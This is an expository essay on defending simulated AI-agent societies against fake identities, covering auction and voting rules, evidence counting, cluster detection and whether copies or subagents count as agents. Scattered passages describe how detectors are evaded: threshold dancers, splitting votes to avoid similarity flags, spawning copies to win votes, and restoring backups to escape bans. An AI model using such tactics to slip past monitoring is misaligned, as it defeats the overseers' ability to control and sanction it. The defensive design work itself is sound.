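Simulated societies often use auctions to allocate resources. A bidder can gain from using extra names in these auctions, even though it pays for everything it wins. The standard rule for selling several items at once, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), allocates the items to maximize their total value to the bidders. It charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the others receive. If every bidder has one name, no bidder can gain by misstating what the items are worth to it.

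Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder offers 8 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. A second bidder values each item at 5, and so the pair at 10. If the second bidder uses one name, it wins both items and pays 8, because the first bidder would otherwise have won the pair, which is worth 8 to it.

The bidder can instead register two names and bid 5 for a different item under each. These bids win both items. Without the first name's bid, the best outcome would give the rival the pair, worth 8. With it, the second name receives an item worth 5. The first name therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3, and the second also pays 3. The bidder gets the same two items for 6 instead of 8, because the rule subtracts the value the other name receives from each name's payment.

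Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, named this tactic false-name bidding. In their example, it lowers the price from 12 to 10. The tactic can also give the items to a bidder who values them less. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who values a pair of items at $80 and faces a rival bid of $100 for the pair. The bidder would lose under one name, but by using two names that each bid $80 for one item, it wins both and pays $20 for each.

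In another of their examples, a bidder uses two names and abandons one to avoid paying. The bidder wants only item B, which it values at $20. One rival bids $100 for both items and another bids $40 for item A. The bidder bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under the other. Both names win, and the VCG rule charges $40 for A and nothing for B. The bidder then abandons the name that owes $40 and keeps B for free. If each name had to deposit the amount of its bid, the bidder would lose money, because it would pay $40 for B, which is worth $20 to it, and A, which it does not want.

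### Why no auction rule avoids the problem entirely

Yokoo and colleagues call a selling rule false-name-proof if every bidder's best strategy is to bid honestly under a single name. They proved that no false-name-proof rule for selling several items always gives the items to those who value them most. The argument works with the numbers above.

Suppose such a rule exists. Two separate bidders each want one item and value it at 5, while the rival offers 8 for the pair. The items must go to the two bidders, since 10 is more than 8. Either could still win by bidding just above 3, so the rule can't charge them more than about 3 each, or they would understate their values.

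If a single bidder who values each item at 5 replaces the two bidders, it could pose as both of them, so the rule can't charge it more than about 6 for the pair.

Finally, a bidder might value each item at only 3.5. The pair is worth 7 to this bidder and 8 to the rival, so the rival should get it. But if the bidder claims to value each item at 5, it gets both for about 6 and gains about 1. The rule therefore rewards lying, which contradicts the assumption.

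A designer can avoid this problem by giving up some efficiency. One simple option is to sell both items as a single lot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Extra names are then useless, because another bid can only raise the price. But if two agents each want one item and value it at 5, they would lose to a rival who bids 8 for the lot, even though together they value the items at 10.

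The VCG rule is safe when no bidder values items more in combination than separately. If the rival had offered 4 for each item instead of 8 for the pair, the other bidder would have paid a total of 8 whether it used one name or two. Yokoo and colleagues show that the rule is also safe for identical units if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. An auction of interchangeable hours of computing time could meet this condition. The auction must also reject bids that violate the condition, because one bidder's irrational bid could make false names profitable for another. Conitzer and Yokoo warn that the condition is of limited use, since people often auction several items together because the items are worth more in combination.

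### Voting when names are free

Votes are much harder to protect than auctions, because voters pay nothing when their choice wins. Conitzer and Yokoo cite the worldwide election of the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which online voters needed only an email address. The organisers also sold additional votes, but people could vote again more cheaply by creating a new address.

One voting rule for two options cannot be exploited even by agents that can freely create extra identities. If every vote is for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. An agent that prefers option X never needs more than one vote. If nobody else votes for the other option, its single vote makes X win. If the others have voted for both options, the coin decides whatever the agent does. If all the others have voted against X, one vote forces a coin toss, and further votes don't change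 that.

In the society of twenty, if nineteen agents want a change and one does not, the change has only an even chance of passing. The dissenter can force the coin toss with its one legitimate vote, without using a false name.

Conitzer proved that no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority voting if it must treat votes alike, treat the two options alike and never penalise an agent for voting. With one vote on each side, the options must have equal chances. If a second vote for X raised X's chance, the agent that cast the first would register another name and cast that vote too. The second vote must therefore make no difference, and the same argument applies to every further vote for X.

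The problem is worse with more than two options. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that the most responsive rule in that case draws two options at random and applies the unanimity test to them. With three options, the draw leaves each one out a third of the time, so even an option that all twenty agents like best wins only two times in three.

### Making the rule fit the cost of a vote

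This result assumes that extra votes are completely free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each agent one free vote and assume that every additional vote costs it an amount *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the agent. If both options have at least one vote, the option that leads by *d* votes should win with probability

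½ + *c* × *d*,

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises the probability of winning by at most *c*, which is worth no more than the vote costs. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other false-name-proof rule gives the leading option a better chance under the same conditions of fairness.

The table gives the leading option's chance of winning among twenty agents.

| Votes | Extra votes free | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.02 | *c* = 0.05 |
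|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 50% | 68% | 86% | 100% |
| 15 to 5 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 11 to 9 | 50% | 52% | 54% | 60% |

To deter extra identities, a registration fee has to offset everything an extra name earns. Wagman and Conitzer instead reduce the benefit of an extra vote until it matches whatever cost already exists, so even a small cost is useful. In large populations with independent preferences, their voting rule almost always chooses the majority's option, because very close votes become rare. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extend the approach to arbitrary costs.

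The designer still has to know the cost of an extra name, which may be lower than it looks. Suppose winning a vote would bring an agent 95 units and an extra name costs 1 unit. Then *c* is about 0.011, and a majority of 19 to 1 wins 69% of the time. But if a name remains valid for fifty votes with the same stakes, its cost per vote is a fiftieth as large, and the majority's chance of winning drops to about 50.4%.

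Agents can also share the cost of extra votes. With *c* at 0.15 and a vote tied at two each, two agents on the same side can each cast one extra vote. Their side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each agent gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it is much less responsive. With *c* at 0.01, a majority of 19 to 1 wins about 53% of the time, down from 68%. Even in a large population, if *c* is 0.1 and each option has the support of between a third and two-thirds of the agents, the coalition-proof rule chooses against the majority at least 40% of the time.

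### Allowing for a known number of false votes

A society can do better if it knows roughly how many of its names are false and has a sensible default, such as keeping its present rules. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, treat the two sides of a vote differently. If false identities make up a share σ of all votes, a proposal needs more than

½ + σ/2

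of the total to replace the status quo. Even if every false identity votes for the proposal, it then passes only with the support of a majority of the genuine agents.

For the society of twenty with *k* false names, the formula requires more than 10 + *k* votes in favour. The false names can supply *k* of these, so more than ten must come from genuine agents. *Safe Voting* (2020) describes an equivalent method of adding *k* imaginary votes for the status quo and then applying ordinary majority rule.

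If one of twenty agents has five false names, a proposal needs 16 of the 25 votes to pass. If the other nineteen agents support it and that agent uses all six of its names to vote against, the proposal passes 19 to 6. Under the unanimity rule, the same agent could have forced a coin toss with a single vote.

But this protection makes obstruction easier. If one agent holds nine false names, a proposal needs 20 votes, so that agent can block the other nineteen, which would take eighteen false names under simple majority rule. With ten false names, the threshold is 21, and the false names can block a change that all twenty genuine agents support. They then make up a third of the votes, which Shahaf and colleagues prove is the limit for a population of any size.

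The rule is also not Sybil-proof in the strict sense. If twelve genuine agents support a proposal that needs sixteen votes, four false votes in favour will pass it. The rule guarantees only that false votes cannot impose a change the genuine majority opposes.

To estimate σ, Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error. This takes far less work than checking everybody, but it still requires a way to recognise a false identity on close inspection. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. Suppose the designer allows for 20% false identities and requires 60% of the votes, but an attacker has twelve extra names. The list has 32 names and a proposal needs 20 votes. The attacker casts 13 of them, so it needs only seven allies among the other nineteen agents. If registration is free, the attacker could add those names after the designer has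 taken the sample.

*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) assumes that each voter's number of identities comes from a probability distribution, which the designer can influence with measures such as puzzles at registration. The designer then wants a statistical method for judging whether the announced winner is the correct one.

Low turnout increases the weight of false votes. If ten of the twenty genuine agents don't vote and five false names do, a third of the votes cast are false. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout* (Meir, Talmon and colleagues, 2022) studies how this affects the trade-off between protecting the status quo and being able to change it. In a simulation, the operator can largely avoid the problem by requiring every agent to vote.

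Shahaf and colleagues also extend the approach to votes on a number, such as a tax rate. The rule ignores enough of the extreme votes to keep false ones from moving the result against the genuine agents' wishes. The approach is less helpful when a society has no acceptable default, such as when it must choose between two new leaders.

### Counting sources of evidence

Agents also vote on questions of fact, such as whether a seller is honest or how much of a resource remains. For these questions a designer can count evidence instead of voters. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, defines an "epistemic Sybil" as a report that adds no information about the truth once the earlier reports are known. In symbols,

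*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

where Θ is the unknown fact, *R* the reports so far, *Z* the new report and *I* the information that *Z* adds about Θ. The new report may come from a different agent and use completely different words. It may also be entirely honest, as when several agents summarise the same document without realising that others have done so.

The text of the reports cannot settle how many sources lie behind them. Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both answer yes. If one is a copy of the other, the probability of yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is

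0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. It will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

Counting every source exactly once would be too crude, because a second reader may notice something that the first one missed. Bara derives a formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If *m* reports share a fraction ρ of their error variance, they are worth

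*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent reports. When ρ is 0, this equals *m*. When ρ is 1, it equals 1.

Bara tested the idea in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each call gave the model a memo that stated one part of a fictional company's quarterly revenue and gave clues to two others, and the model had to work out the total. The memos contained errors, so even a perfect reader could not always find the true figure. Bara then combined the answers into an estimate with a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time.

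With one report, the range contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, a method that treated them as independent produced ranges that contained the truth only 26.3% of the time, because the extra reports made the ranges much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. A method that accounted for the shared memo produced ranges that contained the truth between 85% and 94% of the time.

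Bara also varied the number of memos while keeping the number of reports at 16. With one memo, the method that assumed independence was right 40.0% of the time and the method that tracked sources 86.0%. With sixteen memos, both reached 92.7%. This is good evidence that the overconfidence came from shared sources.

The source-tracking method still fell short of 95% because repeated readings of a memo tended to contain the same mistakes. From a separate set of cases, Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.72. When the formula includes this correlation, 32 reports on one memo count as about 1.2 independent reports, rather than about 2.8. A method that included the correlation was right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time, although Bara decided to test it only after seeing the simpler method fail.

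Another experiment tested whether software could identify common sources from similar wording. Bara took groups of four reports, based on either one memo or four, and replaced their explanations with text in similar or different vocabulary. A program that grouped reports by similarity found 1.4 more groups on average when the vocabulary differed. Raising the number of memos from one to four changed its count by only 0.04. Bara designed the rewording as a stress test, so the result shows that such a program can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on ordinary reports.

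All these tests used one small model and one kind of invented document. They also gave the source-tracking method a correct record of who had read what. If independent evidence counts for more, agents have a reason to hide that they share a source, and Bara leaves open how to get truthful records. The operator of a closed simulation can keep such a record by logging which documents each agent opens. Even then, two documents may draw on the same earlier one.

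In the society of twenty, an agent that repeats one observation under six names would therefore add nothing after the first report. The method cannot help when the agents vote on what they want. Nineteen agents that prefer equal shares may have the same reasons, but each still has its own interest in the result.

### Small starting weights

A popular compromise is to let newcomers vote but give their votes very little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses it in rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An established agent's weight depends on its record, while every newcomer has a fixed minimum weight, *w*. Because *w* is above zero, the combined weight of *m* new identities, *m* × *w*, grows with *m*.

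Suppose that *w*, the weight of a new name, is 0.05 and each of the twenty established agents has a weight of 0.5. If one of them attacks, the other nineteen have a combined weight of 9.5, so the attacker needs 181 new names for a majority. With equal votes, it would need nineteen. The small weight means the attacker must create almost ten times as many names, but where names are free, it only has to run the same loop for longer.

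Johnson's rules give stronger protection by barring newcomers from reviewing contributions until they have taken part a certain number of times and have a good enough reputation. This is a form of dues, but an attacker can put many names through the qualifying period at once. In simulations with 100 agents, some of them unreliable or hostile, 82.6% of the items the system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under majority vote. Johnson left a full analysis of deliberate attacks to later work, so these figures do not measure resistance to large numbers of new names.

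A designer could remove the dependence on *m* by fixing the combined weight of all newcomers, say at 0.5. Together they could then outweigh at most one established agent, however many names an attacker registered. But an attacker with 99 new names would leave a single honest newcomer with a weight of 0.005, a tenth of its weight under the fixed minimum.

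## The case for judging identities by their behaviour

If a designer cannot charge newcomers enough, check who owns each name, or find a Sybil-proof rule for the decision at hand, the society's records can still help. Identities that one party runs for a common purpose often act alike or favour one another, so the designer can look for groups that behave as one and reduce their combined influence. Nobody has to pay or prove who they are, and honest agents lose nothing unless the detector mistakes them for a group.

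This approach may also penalise separate agents that have agreed to act together, because a Sybil attack and collusion can look identical in the records. That may suit a designer who wants to limit all coordinated manipulation, but it conflicts with a rule of one vote per agent.

### Signs that identities belong together

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, describe "usage pumping", in which agents repeatedly call on one another's services to look popular. It typically appears in the records as a tightly connected cluster with sudden spikes in mutual calls. Frequent dealings between agents are one of four signals a detector can use, and each signal has innocent explanations.

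| Signal | What a designer can measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | How often two identities make the same choice | They share a model or have the same interests |
| Frequent dealings | The share of a group's dealings that stay inside it | Its members need one another's specialised services |
| Mutual praise | How far ratings inside the group exceed ratings from outsiders | Regular partners treat one another well |
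| Common timing | How often two identities act at nearly the same moment | Both are responding to the same event |

A behavioural signal means little without a baseline. If twenty agents choose partners at random, any six of them will have about 26% of their dealings with one another, because five of each member's nineteen possible partners are in the group. A share of 80% would be worth investigating.

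Some attacks produce few of these signals. The accounts in Kerr and Cohen's proliferation attack, for example, didn't need to trade with or praise one another. Similar wording is also easy to disguise, as Bara's rewording experiment showed.

### Cliques that inflate their usage

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested a ranking method called AgentRank-UC against usage pumping. It computes a usage ranking much as PageRank, Google's original method, ranked web pages: an agent ranks highly if highly ranked agents often call on it. A separate competence ranking gives more weight to calls with good results and less to slow, expensive or risky ones. If *x* is an agent's share of the usage ranking and *y* its share of the competence ranking, its final score is proportional to

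*x*^*p* × *y*^(1 − *p*),

where *p*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With *p* at 0.5, an agent with 4% of usage and 1% of competence scores the same as one with 2% of each. Popularity without good results therefore counts for less.

The experiment included a clique of five to ten agents that preferred to call one another. The clique's members succeeded at about half their tasks and were slightly slower and riskier than average. The simulation ran for 36 periods, and after the first five, the latest rankings influenced whom agents called. A clique that inflated its rank could therefore also attract calls from agents outside it.

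Krishanamachari and Rajesh compared AgentRank-UC with rankings by usage alone, by competence alone and by each agent's observed success rate. They used this last ranking as an ideal benchmark because the simulation supplied enough accurate results to reveal each agent's true ability. The table gives the range across three types of task.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of total rank | Average competence of the top ten agents outside the clique |
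|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Competence alone | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Observed success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

Compared with ranking by usage alone, AgentRank-UC cut the clique's share by about a quarter, and ranking by competence alone cut it by almost half, so including usage only helped the clique in this test. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that some weight on usage is useful when performance data is sparse or noisy.

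The clique inflated its calls but did not lie about their results, which the simulation drew from its members' true abilities. A real clique could also raise its competence ranking by reporting that every internal call had succeeded. Krishanamachari and Rajesh list inflated success reports as a threat, but this experiment did not include them.

They also prove a limit on what a clique can gain by inflating its usage, but the limit is loose. Suppose ten of 100 agents form a clique with 8% of the competence ranking, and *p* is 0.5. Suppose also that the usage ranking follows recorded calls with a weight of 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, and otherwise treats all agents equally. The theorem then guarantees only that the clique's share of the final ranking stays below about 88%. The shares in the experiment were much smaller, but the experiment tested only one modest attack. Every new name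 also gets a small baseline score because the usage ranking treats agents equally apart from their calls, so a clique could keep adding to its score by registering more names.

### Cluster detection in SWARM

AgentRank-UC discounts undeserved popularity without identifying who belongs to a group. SWARM, a framework for simulating societies of agents, includes tools that look for groups directly. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain how it works. Each interaction gets an estimated probability *p* of being beneficial, based on signals such as progress on the task and how often the work had to be redone. If a beneficial interaction creates *s*⁺ units of value and a harmful one destroys *s*⁻, the expected surplus is

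*S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻.

The expected harm to others is (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *h* is the size of the harm. The agent that starts the interaction receives

θ*S* − τ − *c* − ρ(1 − *p*)*h* + *wr*.

Here θ is the agent's share of the surplus, τ is its payment to the partner, *c* is the cost the society's rules impose on it, and ρ is the fraction of the harm it must bear. The last term adds its reputation, *r*, with weight *w*. In the baseline setting, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and the two agents split the surplus equally. When *p* is 0.7, an interaction therefore has a surplus of 1.1 and gives each agent 0.55 before the other terms.

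A researcher can switch on various "levers", most of which work by raising *c*. One of them, collusion detection, monitors how often each pair of agents interacts and penalises statistically unusual patterns. According to the SWARM project page, it also looks for pairs that exploit others at correlated times. Another requires agents to post a stake.

The software also has a Sybil detection lever. SWARM AI Safety, the group that maintains the software, says the lever penalises "behaviorally similar clusters". Its guide, *SWARM Safety*, describes the lever's function as "Identify duplicate agents". Two agents can behave similarly without being duplicates, so a lever that measures similarity will identify duplicates only when duplicates behave alike and other agents don't.

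No published SWARM result shows how well this lever works. Aiersilan and Savitt describe seven levers, and this is not one of them. Their experiments varied five of the seven, leaving out staking and collusion detection. One scenario had collusion detection switched on, but they did not also run it with detection off. The guide's findings and case studies do not cover Sybil detection either, although the guide calls collusion detection "the critical lever" when a society is close to collapse.

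### The cost of strict governance

The SWARM experiments give some idea of the losses penalties can cause. Aiersilan and Savitt compared a society with no governance to one under strict governance. The strict rules taxed transactions at 10%, audited a quarter of interactions and reduced every reputation by 15% each period. They also included a "circuit breaker", which temporarily froze any agent whose recent interactions had an average estimated probability of harm above 0.35.

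Total welfare was 40.2% lower under the strict rules (108.50) than without governance (181.38). Toxicity, the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful, was 0.300 in both cases. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict governance reduced welfare without improving safety.

However, the two societies also had different agents and payoffs. The ungoverned one had three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict one also had a second opportunist and an adversary that tried to cause as much harm as possible, and harmful interactions did more damage there. Equal toxicity could therefore mean that the rules had no effect, or that they offset the effect of a worse population.

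A better test changes one lever at a time within the strict society. The table compares the loosest setting of each lever with the strict setting, which gave a welfare of 108.5 and a toxicity of 0.300.

| Lever | Loosest setting | Welfare at loosest setting | Toxicity at loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | None | 136.2 | 0.294 |
| Circuit breaker | Threshold of 0.80 | 147.0 | 0.327 |
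| Audits | None | 111.9 | 0.299 |
| Reputation decay | None | 117.7 | 0.292 |

The tax, audits and reputation decay reduced welfare without making interactions safer. The circuit breaker lowered toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. Its threshold mattered a great deal. Toxicity was about 0.33 at thresholds of both 0.20 and 0.50, but welfare was only 38.2 at 0.20.

The agents followed fixed scripts, and most did not respond to penalties, so the experiments could not show whether a tax or an audit would deter an agent that did respond. In a separate study of 42 runs described in the guide, governance lowered toxicity by an average of 0.071, but it reduced welfare by 57.6% when no adversaries were present. The evidence that governance can reduce welfare is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fails to improve safety.

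### When half the flagged identities are honest

Penalties for suspected groups also fall on honest identities, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of a society's 1,000 identities are false, and that a detector flags 90% of false identities and 5% of honest ones. It flags 45 false identities and about 48 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the identities it flags are honest.

The detector is accurate, but it still flags many honest identities because they outnumber false ones by nineteen to one. If only ten identities were false, it would flag nine of them and about 50 honest ones. With 50 false identities, catching them all would hardly help, because the detector would still flag 48 honest ones. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would help far more, leaving fewer than ten honest identities among about 55 flagged.

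Whether the original detector is good enough depends on how the designer uses its results. Banning every identity it flags would reduce the false share of votes from 5% to about 0.6%, making a majority vote much safer, but it would also exclude about 48 agents that had done nothing wrong.

### Independent agents on the same model

The calculation assumes that every honest agent has the same chance of a false alarm. In a society of language-model agents, false alarms may fall mainly on agents that share a model. Two such agents with similar instructions may choose the same words, prefer the same partners and react to events in the same way, even if they have different owners and have never communicated.

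Suppose that a detector compares votes and flags any two agents that agree on at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions. If both vote at random, they will agree that often about 2% of the time. Now suppose instead that they run on one model that gives its preferred answer to each question 90% of the time. The two agents choose independently, but they agree on any given question with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

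They then have about an 86% chance of agreeing on at least 15 questions. A detector that rarely flags two random voters would flag most pairs of honest agents on this model.

The designer could bring false alarms for these pairs back to about 2% by flagging only those that agree on all 20 questions. But an attacker with two names could avoid detection by splitting its votes on one unimportant question.

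Shared misconduct does not prove a common owner either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour arising from an agent's context may be correlated across instances. Several agents could therefore start cheating at the same time because they had encountered similar situations, without having planned it together.

A fairer detector would test whether two agents agree more often than their shared model and information can explain. In a simulation, the designer can run separate instances of the model on the same inputs, with no contact between them, and use their rate of agreement as the baseline. *Critical Mass* (2026) develops a related framework for distinguishing harmless joint behaviour from collusion, based on how much information agents' actions carry about one another's later actions. Either method could miss an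 attacker whose identities behave just like independent instances.

### Appeals and graded penalties

Because a detector cannot be certain, a designer can treat its result as a reason to investigate. In the society of 1,000, only about 93 identities would need a closer check, such as proof that they have different owners. If the reviewer judges nine cases in ten correctly, appeals would restore about 43 of the 48 honest identities among them and let four or five false ones back in. This greatly reduces the work of checking identities, but someone must still be able to do it.

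Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest random audits of 1% to 5% of the pairs of agents that deal with each other. Auditors could compare the number of calls that one agent reports making with the number its partner reports receiving. This would catch an agent that invented calls to an honest partner. But a clique controls both reports, and in usage pumping the calls really take place, so the totals would match.

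Graded penalties limit the harm from mistakes without requiring a final verdict. If each flagged identity keeps half a vote, false identities hold about 2.9% of the total voting weight. A ban would reduce that share to 0.6%, but half votes leave the 48 wrongly flagged honest agents with some influence. Krishanamachari and Rajesh similarly propose tolerating small discrepancies, reducing the weight of agents that fail audits and excluding them only in serious cases, but they did not simulate these responses.

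Gradual penalties also give attackers less reason to stay just below a cutoff. Aiersilan and Savitt tested "threshold dancers", agents programmed to stay just below the limit that triggers a freeze. The society with these agents had the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, 354.80, but its toxicity was 0.353 and it failed the safety criteria in every run. If the penalty rises steadily with suspicion, an attacker can still reduce its losses by acting less like a group, but there is no cutoff below which it is safe.

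The right penalty also depends on what is being decided. Reducing the combined weight of similar agents can be sensible on a question of fact, even if all of them are honest, but it is riskier in a vote about how to divide resources. Counting six similar names as one vote would correct the result if one agent held all six, but it would remove five legitimate votes if the names belonged to six independent agents.

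## Whether a copy or subagent should count as a separate agent

Fees, owner registries, Sybil-proof rules and cluster detection all require the society to decide which identities belong to one participant. This is easy for a seller with nine accounts, because a single program controls them all. It is much harder when an agent copies itself and the copy works elsewhere for months, or when an agent starts a subagent to do a real job. Treating the copy or subagent as a false identity may deny a vote to a genuine participant, but counting it as a separate agent lets any agent create more voters.

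*Artificial Persons* (2026) connects the problem to the principle of "one person, one vote", which presupposes that persons are separate and easy to count. If a system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains.

### Five ways to count

A society could count running instances, giving a share to every program with its own working memory. It could count continuous memories, so that a copy becomes separate only after it has built up enough history of its own. It could count lineages, giving one share to an agent and all its descendants together, or it could count accountable parties. It could also ignore the number of agents and measure what they contribute, such as work done or, on questions of fact, independent evidence.

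In a closed simulation, the accountable party is usually the agent that made the others, so counting lineages often gives the same result as counting parties. The counts differ if one owner starts two unrelated agents (two lineages, one party) or sells a copy of an agent (one lineage, two parties).

Suppose again that twenty agents share 100 units a round, and consider three cases. In the first, one of the agents starts a subagent for a task that takes a single round. In the second, the agent has made a copy that has now run separately for months. In the third, the society bans the agent, and its operator restores a backup from before the offence. The table gives the units per round that go to the agent and its offspring together. Their share of the votes is the same as their share of the units.

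| What the society counts | Subagent for one task | Copy after months apart | Backup restored after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Continuous memories | 5.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Lineages | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Accountable parties | 5.0 | 5.0, or 9.5 if the copy has a new owner | 0 |
| Contributions | Depends on work done | Depends on work done | Depends on work done |

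Reputation and blame do not follow automatically from the count, because they also depend on what a new agent inherits.

### A subagent that lives for one task

Counting each instance as a separate agent works badly for voting. An agent could start nineteen subagents just before a vote, win by 20 to 19 and shut them down afterwards. Even when an agent isn't trying to gain votes, the number of subagents mostly reflects how it organises its work. One agent may search six documents in turn while another starts six subagents to search them at once, but that is no reason to give the second agent more votes. When a society pays for work, however, six subagents can fairly earn more than one if they get more done.

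A subagent's own reputation is of little use if the subagent will soon be discarded. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that people typically create language-model agents for one task and then discard them, so sanctions on the agent itself do not work. Ye and Tan instead set limits in advance and stop an agent that exceeds its budget. Any lasting praise or blame has to go to the parent or its owner.

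Many current systems do not give a subagent a lasting name. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that these systems identify an agent by its place in the workflow, so when the system retries a failed request, a different process may answer from the same place. In 45 of the 147 recorded runs they examined, agents repeated failed requests without checking that the retry had reached the same endpoint. In such a system, a reputation for "the reviewer" would belong to a role that several processes might have filled.

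### A copy that diverges for months

A long-lived copy has a better claim to be a separate agent, but researchers disagree about what makes an AI agent the same one over time. The post *models differ in identity propensities* lists six possible boundaries: the instance, the model's weights, all the instances running at once, the model family across versions, the character, and the whole system of model, memory, tools and social context. Some of these would make strange voting rules; for example, if the weights were the agent, twenty agents running on one model would share one vote.

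*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares two views that locate a mind in a persona. In the first, the persona exists within a single instance, and in the second, the model sustains it across many instances. The main objection to the second view is that separate instances lack psychological connections, such as shared memories.

An external memory can supply some of those connections. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that two agents with the same persona can accumulate different memories, and that an agent may keep its history when its underlying model changes, though the new model may use that history differently. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a contrary view, in which changing the model ends one "virtual instance" even if the user's conversation continues. If a society applied this view to its sanctions, an agent could escape its debts by switching models.

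*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents whose continuity depends almost entirely on their records. The agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, waking at intervals. The language model remembers nothing between sessions, so each time an agent wakes, it first loads files in which it has described who it is and how it should act. One agent observed in its logs that a self without memory was reading its predecessor's diary each time. It took the name sami and left a message: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." Sami is a single agent if we count by memory, but a long series of short-lived agents if we count by instance.

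The researchers also measured how clearly the agents' writing differed. In text the agents wrote without being prompted by a message, the difference was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In their Discord conversations, it stayed near zero. A society that used public conversation to decide whether the agents were separate would have missed the difference.

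This is some evidence that agents with separate histories become less alike, but it provides little information about copies. The six agents used several different models, and the researchers changed the agents' software and instructions during the run. The measure also reflected what the agents wrote about, and differences in topic may not indicate stable differences in character.

A society that uses memories to decide whether agents are separate also needs a way to check those memories. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) is designed to distinguish an agent with a recorded history from one that improvises from a description. For example, a tester might ask where the agent found the best matcha when it lived in Japan. An agent with only a public profile is likely to invent a tea shop. But a full copy would know everything the original knew when they separated, so a tester could tell the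 two apart only by asking about later events.

Even with a perfect test of whether copies have diverged, an agent could exploit the voting rule by making its copies diverge on purpose. If a copy gets a vote after 100 rounds of separate history, an agent can make enough copies for a majority, give them different tasks and wait 100 rounds. The copies might disagree by then, but the agent could choose tasks that are unlikely to change their views on the question it cares about.

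Giving each lineage one vote prevents an agent from gaining votes by copying itself, but this becomes less reasonable as the copies diverge. Two agents that have disagreed for years would still share a vote. If all twenty agents in a society descended from the same original, the society would have only one vote. A designer can avoid this extreme by starting a new lineage for each founding member, but each founder's descendants would still share one vote.

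The copy's reputation should probably change with time. At the moment of copying, the parent's record predicts both agents' behaviour equally well, because they have the same program and memories. After months of different experience, the copy's own record is a better guide to its behaviour. Blame is simpler, because it can be divided by date. If the original owed a fine of 30 units before the split, the two should owe 30 between them. Each should answer for its own conduct after the split, unless one directed the other.

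### An agent restored from backup

Suppose an agent behaves well for twenty rounds, cheats in round 25 and is banned in round 30. Its operator then restores a backup from round 20. A society that counts instances would treat the restored agent as new. One that counts memories might also let it back in, because it has no memory of the offence. This is whitewashing, except that the agent could keep its good reputation from round 20 instead of starting from zero.

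Restoring a backup can also be an honest repair. If the agent cheated because it had read a malicious message in round 24, restoring a backup from before that round removes the cause, and continuing the ban would exclude an agent that now works properly. The society could keep the offence on record and still collect compensation, but reconsider the ban after checking the repair. The restored agent may not remember the offence, but the compensation still discourages its operator from using backups to escape punishment.

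Restoring an agent to an earlier state without losing its history requires a record separate from the agent's memory. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can modify themselves, rewinding an agent adds an entry to its log and does not erase the later history. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a restored version a new identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. The restored version does not get back any budget the agent has spent since that earlier version. If the agent started with 100 units and has spent 60, the restored version has at most 40.

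The OpenLife agents devised their own procedure for moving to a new host. An encrypted copy of an agent may migrate only after the group agrees that the agent's old host has died, which makes it less likely that two versions of the agent will run at once. The agents also use a "proof of life", which combines cryptographic summaries of an agent's memories, signed by other agents, with evidence that the agent has passed an authentication gateway by itself and has run continuously on its own budget.

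These signatures can show that a memory has not changed since a peer signed it, but they cannot distinguish an original from an exact copy, because both would produce the same summary. The procedure also depends on the peers being separate parties. An operator who controlled enough of them could have them confirm a death that had not happened. Masumori and colleagues report no tests of the procedure against such attacks.

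### What a child should inherit

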